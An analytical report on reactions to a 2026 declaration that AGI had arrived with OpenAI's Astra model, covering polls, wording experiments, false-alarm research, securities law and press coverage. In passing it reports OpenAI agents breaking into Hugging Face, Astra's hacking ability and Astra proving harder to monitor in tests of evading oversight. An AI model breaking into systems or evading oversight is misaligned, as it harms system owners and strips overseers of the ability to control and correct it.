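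These figures don't show that the AGI announcement worried anyone, because opinion of AI was already worsening in March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that month that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. Even earlier, Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) found more support than opposition for a pause on AI research in a 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults.

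There was other alarming news too. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and by mid-September the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published that month, referred to a week of warnings about AI's risks, not to the arrival of AGI.

A daily poll with identical questions could have given a better estimate of how these statements affected public opinion. Brockman's words and the new model arrived on the same day, so comparing answers from 2 and 4 September would not have separated their effects. Huang's post on 6 September would have been a cleaner test because no model was released with it, though far fewer people may have noticed it.

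### Experiments on wording

Experiments can separate the effect of a word from the effect of the news it describes, but none appears to have tested the label "AGI" in a declaration. The closest experiments tested other terms, with mixed results.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which researchers varied the name of an automated decision-making system. The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. This shows that a label can matter when people know little else about a system, as is usual when they see a headline about a new model.

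A larger experiment found almost no effect from a different kind of wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave US participants seven or eight pages of excerpts from articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of them read versions with human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and the other half read versions without it. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and 815 people passed the reading test.

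Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Across both technologies, they measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, trust in safety testing and expectations about jobs. The evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain language for 12 of them and was inconclusive for the other.

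The 97 people who read the articles about danger took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and lost some confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if a change was real than if there was none, were about 147,000 and 37 respectively. Even these articles had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

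Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. An AGI declaration doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it makes a substantive claim about what a machine can do but, without a definition, gives people hardly any information. It might therefore have a larger effect than a verb like "think" and a smaller one than several pages about catastrophe. This is a guess that the experiment proposed in the section on graded scales could test.

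#### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The Bryson Gillette survey gives some idea of how much the level matters. Respondents first read about "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or treating patients as well as a specialist doctor. They later read about "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks and can improve itself.

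| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban it, or allow it only once people have confirmed it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Share who saw each listed benefit as a good reason to develop it | 57–83% | 53–67% |
| Share who saw each listed risk as a good reason not to | 59–64% | 61–66% |
| Expected within | 2 years (49%) | 5 years (49%) |

The forecasts in the last row come from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Opposition was eight percentage points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. People were about equally worried by the listed risks at both levels but found the benefits of superhuman AI less attractive, though the lists for the two levels were not identical.

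This comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels, because the same people read both descriptions in a fixed order, and the descriptions differed in much more than their names. People also read in the second description that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take only months or weeks, which could have alarmed them on its own. At most, the results suggest that a company announcing "superintelligence" would meet somewhat more opposition than one announcing "AGI", if it also explained the difference.

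A change in perceived risk would probably affect support for regulation, but trust matters too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in a US survey that people who saw more risk or trusted the government more tended to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies more tended to support it less. An impressive declaration could therefore raise support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous, but also lower it by making AI companies seem more competent.

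### Repeated false alarms

Altman, Huang and others had claimed AGI, or something close to it, before September 2026. Critics worry that if executives keep announcing AGI too early, people will ignore a later announcement that matters. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and the best evidence about it comes from weather warnings.

Some of that evidence supports the worry. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. They found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Respondents did not know their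 county's rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving a frost forecast. Many false alarms made them less likely to follow advice, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more. The cry-wolf effect therefore seems to exist, but it is weaker and less consistent than the fable suggests.

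AGI declarations differ from tornado warnings in ways that could lessen or worsen the false-alarm problem. People soon learn whether a tornado came, but nobody can establish that AGI did not arrive if the speaker never defined it, so people may not count a premature declaration as a false alarm. People are also expected to take shelter after a tornado warning, but they have nothing to do after hearing "Welcome to the AGI era." The greater danger may be that people start to ignore the same companies' specific warnings, such as OpenAI's about Astra's hacking ability. No known study has tested this.

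### How officials respond

How officials respond to an announcement may depend on what they think "AGI" means. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). A vague declaration that AGI has arrived leaves officials to define the term themselves and implies that they have no time left.

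The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues distinguishes three things an official might mean by AGI: a technical capability, its deployment in the economy, and the transformation of society. If AGI means a capability, officials should respond to the announcement by testing the system. If it means deployment, they should look at employment and productivity, which a product launch cannot change immediately. An official who thinks society has already been transformed might conclude that ordinary planning has failed and turn to emergency powers.

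A shared definition would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move experts' forecasts by 10 to 15 years. An official who told five advisers what AGI meant and then asked them whether Brockman was right could therefore still get five different answers.

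In Washington, the best-documented reactions after Astra's launch concerned the speed and danger of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. In one poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The Sanders–Casar ban came out on launch day, too soon to be a response to the launch.

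The order of events alone can't show that the declaration influenced policy. Good evidence would be an official document that cites it, a deadline that someone moved because of it, or testimony from the people who made the decision, but none has come to light. The US government had reviewed Astra before Brockman spoke, so at least some officials already knew more about the model than they could have learned from his remarks.

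### How investors respond

Investors have to consider what the speakers stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and owns part of it, so Huang's shareholders benefit if people expect demand for computing power to keep growing. Brockman's company, OpenAI, was seeking far more capital than private investors usually provide. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and might file as early as the second half of 2026.

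Exaggeration could help or hurt a company about to sell shares. The company might gain if people believed it had built AGI first, but that belief could also bring stricter regulation or make its next model look like a disappointment. Siegler predicted that proclamations of AGI would not help with the growing backlash against AI.

#### Why the market reaction is hard to measure

OpenAI had no public share price in September 2026, so Nvidia's is the obvious place to look for an effect. Economists would use an event study, in which they estimate how Nvidia's shares normally move with the wider market, predict the return for the day of the announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the "abnormal" return, which might be due to the news.

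The timing was bad for such a study. Huang posted on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. US markets did not reopen until Tuesday 8 September, and by then investors had several days of other news to absorb. Brockman's statement coincided with the release of Astra, and Fried notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced new models that week.

Even a large effect on a share price could go undetected. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. An abnormal return would then have to be about 4%, or $200 billion for a company worth $5 trillion, before a statistician could be reasonably sure it was not chance. Huang's post could have added $50 billion to Nvidia's value without anyone being able to show it, so stories that credit a single day's rise or fall to the word "AGI" deserve suspicion.

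#### What securities law covers

US securities law forbids knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Regulators have acted against some exaggerated claims about AI, which they call "AI washing".

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. The prosecutors alleged that he had advertised the app as using AI to complete purchases when workers abroad were completing them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

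Both cases involved facts that investigators could check. "AGI has arrived" is much harder to prove false, because a court would first have to choose a definition. Judges often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. Brockman also presented his view as a personal opinion. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

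Huang's post also said that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were coming, a claim that would be easier to test than the one about AGI and that bears directly on his company's sales. If he had known that number was wrong, Nvidia's shareholders would have had a much stronger complaint about it than about the AGI claim.

Claiming to have built AGI would carry more legal risk for OpenAI if it went public. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have good reason to want a definition of AGI, and evidence that Astra met it, before the company put "we have built AGI" in a prospectus. Investors would learn more about the company's confidence from whether the phrase appears there than from a remark at a press briefing.

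### News outlets and outside experts

Reporters who covered the launch generally attributed the claim and added doubts, but some attributed it to the wrong speaker. The headlines of Fried's and Information Age's articles both attributed the announcement of the AGI era to "OpenAI", and Musser opened by writing that the company had said AGI may have arrived. The body of Fried's article explained that Brockman had spoken only for himself, but people who read only the headline would have mistaken his belief for the company's position.

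Outside experts were mostly sceptical, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He was making a prediction, not reporting a test result, and he assumed a strict definition that requires AGI to match every human cognitive ability. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because "general" covers too much.

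Rebecca Johnson argued that a high benchmark score shows only that a system is good at that benchmark, and that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI without a stable definition and a way to measure it. Her objection does not depend on finding a task that Astra fails. If she is right, experts who confidently denied that Astra was AGI had the same problem as Brockman.

The attention to AGI may have drawn readers away from more useful news. Fried reported that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Siegler considered this arguably far more important than the declaration, since it could be a step towards AI that improves itself. Fried also reported that OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and had called the decline serious. Both findings are specific enough for regulators to follow up.

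### What an informative announcement would state

A company would have to answer seven questions for people to be able to judge its claim that AGI has arrived. OpenAI answered some of them at Astra's launch, but mostly in documents unrelated to AGI.

| Question | What people learned at the Astra launch |
|---|---|
| What does AGI mean here? | Nothing definite. Brockman called the concept fuzzy and left the decision to others. |
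| Which system is it? | Astra, "about this time" or an era, depending on the sentence. Customers received a version with some hacking functions blocked. |
| Which tests support the claim? | Many benchmark scores, but no rule linking them to AGI and no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. |
| What was the test set-up? | ARC Prize published both ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter. Many reports gave only the higher one. |
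| Where does the system fail? | OpenAI disclosed weaknesses, including worse monitorability, but did not relate them to the AGI claim. |
| Who checked? | ARC Prize and the security firm Irregular each tested particular abilities. Nobody checked whether Astra was AGI, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that. |
| What changes as a result? | Nothing that depended on AGI. The restrictions on access followed from the Critical rating in cybersecurity. |

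OpenAI could have answered all seven in a short paragraph. It might have written that the version of Astra on sale learned unfamiliar puzzle games with fewer moves than the median person when its software preserved its reasoning, and scored 62.7% when the software did not. ARC Prize had verified both results. OpenAI had not published a measurement of how much paid work Astra could do, so it could not say whether the model met the Charter's definition of AGI. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and only approved testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions because of its hacking ability.

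Such a paragraph would have made a duller headline than "Welcome to the AGI era". It might also have failed to correct a mistaken impression, just as accurate training failed to correct the AutonoDrive group's. The limits would therefore need to be in the same sentence as the claim, so that a reporter would have to quote them together.
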